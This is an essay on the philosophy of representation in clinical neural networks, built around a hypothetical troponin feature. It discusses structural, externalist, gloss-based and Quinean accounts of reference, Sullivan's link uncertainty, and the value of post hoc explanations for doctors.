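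### Structural resemblance

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Williams and colleagues describe a family of theories that extend this idea to internal states, so that what a state represents depends on how its relations to other states match relations in the world. They cite work applying such theories to neural networks.

Suppose T takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the recorded troponin range rises. The order of these values matches the order of the recorded ranges, but it could equally match the amount of damaged muscle, the doctor's level of concern, and the patient's risk. Resemblance therefore doesn't determine which of these four things T refers to.

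Defenders can reply that one should compare the whole network rather than one feature, because a larger structure should rule out more candidates. Kidney disease can also raise troponin, so T's relation to a kidney feature might match the relations between diseases better than it matches those between billing codes. Training would supply the relations among features, and designers could add others, such as GRAM's hierarchy of codes.

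Poldrack argues that systems which behave intelligently must contain states that reflect the structure of the world. There are far more possible greyscale images of 1.5 million pixels than atoms in the observable universe, so no system could recognise objects by memorising every image. Just 300 yes-or-no entries in a medical record also allow more combinations than there are atoms, so a network that predicts well for new patients must have captured some structure. But some of that structure may come from how hospitals work. For example, a network can exploit the fact that doctors order tests at 4 am for patients who can't wait.

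### Inherited reference and designers' intentions

People often refer to things they know little about. Someone who has only heard the word "sepsis" can ask a doctor about sepsis, because the word's history connects the speaker to people who can identify the condition. Externalists about content hold that reference depends on such outside facts as well as on what is in the speaker's head. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that externalist theories could apply to AI systems once philosophers remove the parts that are specific to humans.

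On this approach, the troponin token refers to a protein in the patient's blood, because laboratory staff use the word that way and the network's designers took the token from their records. The output "heart attack" refers to heart attacks for a similar reason. T might inherit its referent from the token, in which case it stands for high troponin in the patient's blood rather than for the entry in the record. Training passes on the token's meaning, and the designers contribute by choosing which human vocabulary the network uses.

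The inheritance is less convincing for hidden features than for inputs and outputs, because nobody uses a hidden feature as a word. FlatASCEND's feature 2187 responds to high troponin, high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement, and no single term in the records covers all three. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* also warns that a network's connection to the world may be so indirect that it represents only people's representations. Duede similarly says that a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. For clinical networks, this objection is weaker for a troponin value, which a machine measures and sends to the record, than for a diagnosis code, which reflects a doctor's judgement and perhaps a billing rule.

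Designers can also give a model's parts referents by saying what they stand for. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin move around a checkerboard. The coins stand for people of different races and the empty spaces for vacant houses, which is enough for the model's purposes. The designer of network A can likewise say what h₂ stands for.

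T is different because training produced it and nobody intended anything by it. The designers intended only for the whole network to predict heart attacks. Someone who later names T can use the name in reports, but naming it does not change how the network works.

What a node refers to can be unclear even when its designers decided in advance what it should represent. When Han and Kim trained their ultrasound network on ejection fractions alone, the two heart volumes it produced were far too small. If the designers' label determines the referent, these outputs refer to volumes and are badly wrong. On an informational theory, the two outputs together carry information about the ratio of the volumes, and they may not represent millilitres at all.

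### Content as a gloss

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, doubts that any causal, functional or structural relation gives an internal state exactly one content. She writes about theories of human vision and movement, but her proposal extends naturally to neural networks. She distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. Mathematical content is the numbers a mechanism's states stand for when it computes a function, and it belongs to the theory of the mechanism. Cognitive content is a gloss that theorists add to explain how computing that function helps with a task, and they choose it partly for ease of explanation.

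In one of her examples, a visual mechanism tracks the edges of objects on Earth. A physically identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, tracks shadows. Both mechanisms compute the same function, but one gloss describes edges and the other shadows. A theorist writing for both planets could use a broader category that covers edges and shadows.

On this view, the mathematical content of T is a number that depends on other numbers. A cardiologist can describe T as representing heart damage, while an auditor of the record system can describe it as representing an entry. T is wrong about the patient with the mixed-up sample if the task is to find damaged hearts, but not if the task is to summarise the chart. Training determines which function the network computes, and designers and users supply the task. When two descriptions explain the network's success at that task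 equally well, this view gives no reason to prefer either.

Egan's account seems to fit clinical networks better than minds. One might object that what a state represents shouldn't depend on who is explaining it. This objection is strong for human thoughts, which seem to have their contents whether or not a scientist takes an interest, but weaker for a hospital's prediction model, because people already decide what the model is for. The account also implies that the question of what T stands for is incomplete unless it names a task.

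### Proxy functions and Newman's objection

W. V. Quine had a more radical reason to doubt that reference is determinate. He argued that we can use a proxy function, which pairs every object with a different one, to reassign the referents of all our words without changing which sentences are true. For example, three patients, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are listed in a circle so that Ana follows Cleo, and only Ana has a damaged heart.

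| Record | T | Ordinary mapping | Proxy mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | active | Ana has a damaged heart | Ben follows someone with a damaged heart |
| Ben's | inactive | Ben does not have a damaged heart | Cleo does not follow someone with a damaged heart |
| Cleo's | inactive | Cleo does not have a damaged heart | Ana does not follow someone with a damaged heart |

The two statements in each row are true in the same circumstances. If T is wrong about Ana on the ordinary mapping, it is equally wrong about Ben on the proxy mapping, so checking the network's accuracy can't distinguish the two mappings. The same method works for relations between patients. One of Quine's examples replaced each physical object with the rest of the universe.

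In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a related problem for theories that rely entirely on structure. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's structural realism, which Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, summarises as the view that science reveals only structural properties of reality. Newman pointed out that any collection of things can have any structure its size allows, if we can choose the relations freely.

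For example, T's values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have an order. So do four chairs in the waiting room, once we pair each chair with a value and call one chair "higher" than another if its value is larger. If a structural theory allows such relations, the claim that T's values match some structure in the world tells us only that the world contains at least four things. Egan makes the same complaint more briefly when she calls such mappings "cheap". (The unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied make causal abstraction trivial in a similar way.)

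### Causes and natural properties

The obvious reply is that T is causally connected to Ana's heart but not to Ben's place in a list. Damaged muscle released troponin into her blood, a machine measured it, and the result activated T, while the waiting-room chairs played no part. Structural theorists can also use this reply by counting only relations that helped produce the activations.

Hilary Putnam, who made arguments similar to Quine's, answered that one can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. Causal theorists respond that causation fixes reference whether or not anyone describes it correctly, so reinterpreting the word makes no difference. Their response is persuasive against the proxy mapping, but causation helps much less in choosing among the original candidates. The heart, the blood, the sample, the entry and the doctor's suspicion that led to the test all lie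 on one causal chain.

David Lewis suggested another restriction in the 1980s. He argued that natural properties, which mark real similarities between things, are better candidates for reference than artificial ones. Having damaged heart muscle is much more natural than following someone with damaged heart muscle, and the invented order of the chairs isn't natural at all. Naturalness could also give a reason to prefer heart disease and lung disease to "overall illness" and "which organ is worse", even when both pairs fit the records equally well.

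If we apply Lewis's restriction by always preferring the more natural referent, we will tend to label features with diseases, even when the network has learned a billing rule. Lewis balanced naturalness against how well an interpretation fits people's use of words. For a network, we would balance it against how well the interpretation fits what the feature does. It is also uncertain which medical categories are natural. Acute kidney injury has dozens of published definitions, and it isn't obvious that any of them marks a real boundary between patients.

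### Proxy functions and changes of weights

Rescaling or reordering a network's hidden units changes its nodes and weights but preserves every prediction. This looks like Quine's argument in reverse, since a proxy function keeps the same terms and changes what they refer to. Evidence from the outputs doesn't determine which nodes and weights a network has, or what they refer to.

Which of two sets of weights a hospital is using is a factual question. An engineer can open the file and see whether it is network A or network B, and the two networks give different risks for the impossible record (0, 1). But no measurement of a network could show that the proxy mapping is wrong and the ordinary one right.

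Parts of two networks with different weights can also have the same referent. Network B has a direction with the same function as h₂ in network A, so both can stand for a high troponin result, much as words in two languages can have the same meaning. The existence of many equivalent weight settings therefore isn't evidence that the networks' contents are arbitrary.

Quine's argument also applies to all speech and writing. If it shows that T has no determinate referent, it shows the same for the word "sepsis" in a doctor's notes. Quine accepted this and held that reference makes sense only relative to a background language. Someone who agrees with him can't use the argument to support a contrast like Duede's, in which inputs and outputs denote parts of the world but hidden units may not.

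The narrower question of whether T refers to the entry, the heart or the doctor's suspicion is a more serious problem for clinical networks. Here, the data for Hadamard's test must include a theory of content and, on many theories, the network's task or history. Otherwise uniqueness fails, because one can choose a theory to suit the answer. T may have a single referent once these are specified, but even a detailed specification can leave more than one candidate, as it does with damage and diagnosed damage.

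### Learning from a model without a complete mapping

Many philosophers of science hold that a model must represent its target before people can learn about the target from it, as *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) explains. If that requires every part of the model to refer to something, opaque networks can teach us very little about disease. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is instead link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model with the phenomenon it is about.

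From the start, the coins in Schelling's model clearly stood for residents and the board for a city. Each coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but it couldn't explain segregation in any real city until researchers had evidence that such preferences influence where people move. Sullivan points out that people can learn from the model without knowing how a programmer implemented it.

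She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of skin to find melanoma. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so there is little link uncertainty.
- Deep Patient has more. It did poorly at predicting diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
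- A third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picks up grooming and the way people pose, which have nothing to do with that theory. Here, link uncertainty is very high.

The comparison is good evidence that opacity alone doesn't determine how much people can learn from a network. The hidden units are still relevant, because researchers sometimes have to know what a network uses before they can look for the right evidence. Sullivan accepts that some high-level knowledge is necessary, and mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

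A mapping can depend on medical evidence. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes cases in which translating a model's output into scientific concepts requires theoretical assumptions about the subject the model is supposed to help explain. The sources that Lasko and colleagues found in hospital records are an example. Experts could label a source as lung cancer because they already knew what lung cancer looks like in a record. They would find it much harder to recognise a disease that nobody had described.

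Ratti answers Humphreys by distinguishing between scientific goals. In cancer genomics, researchers who want to explain how a tumour develops need to match a model's parts with genes and processes, and he considers this impossible for the most accurate models. Researchers who want to sort tumours into types can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements without that match. Ratti also warns that opaque models may lead biologists to favour prediction and classification over explanation because the models serve those goals well.

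### Post hoc explanations for doctors

Doctors also have practical reasons for wanting to know why a network made a prediction. A post hoc explanation uses a second model, built from the network's inputs and outputs, to approximate how the network reached its output. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the result. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that these explanations can't be completely faithful, since one that was would match the original model and could replace it. Researchers have obtained reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

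*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that these explanations are approximate but argues that they can still help. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had saliency maps. The maps made them more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. We also rely on human experts' explanations, which often fail to match the process that produced their judgements.

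Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge contrary results, including studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a system or perform worse. The radiology study therefore shows that explanations can help under some conditions. It measured the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, which can improve whether or not anyone knows what the hidden units stand for.

Some explanations work only because the inputs already have meanings. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, discuss counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. "You would have received the loan if your income had been £45,000" is helpful, but the same calculation applied to an image can produce an adversarial example, a change to a few pixels that makes a network misclassify the picture for no apparent reason. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining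 networks that work on raw data requires a way to interpret their hidden layers.

That conclusion matters more for scans than for coded records. A prediction from Network A can be explained by saying "the predicted risk would have been 12% instead of 73% if the troponin result had not been high". To understand this, the doctor needs to know what the input means but not what h₂ means. For the patient whose sample the laboratory mixed up, the explanation would still be true of the network, but the doctor would still have to find out whether the heart was damaged.
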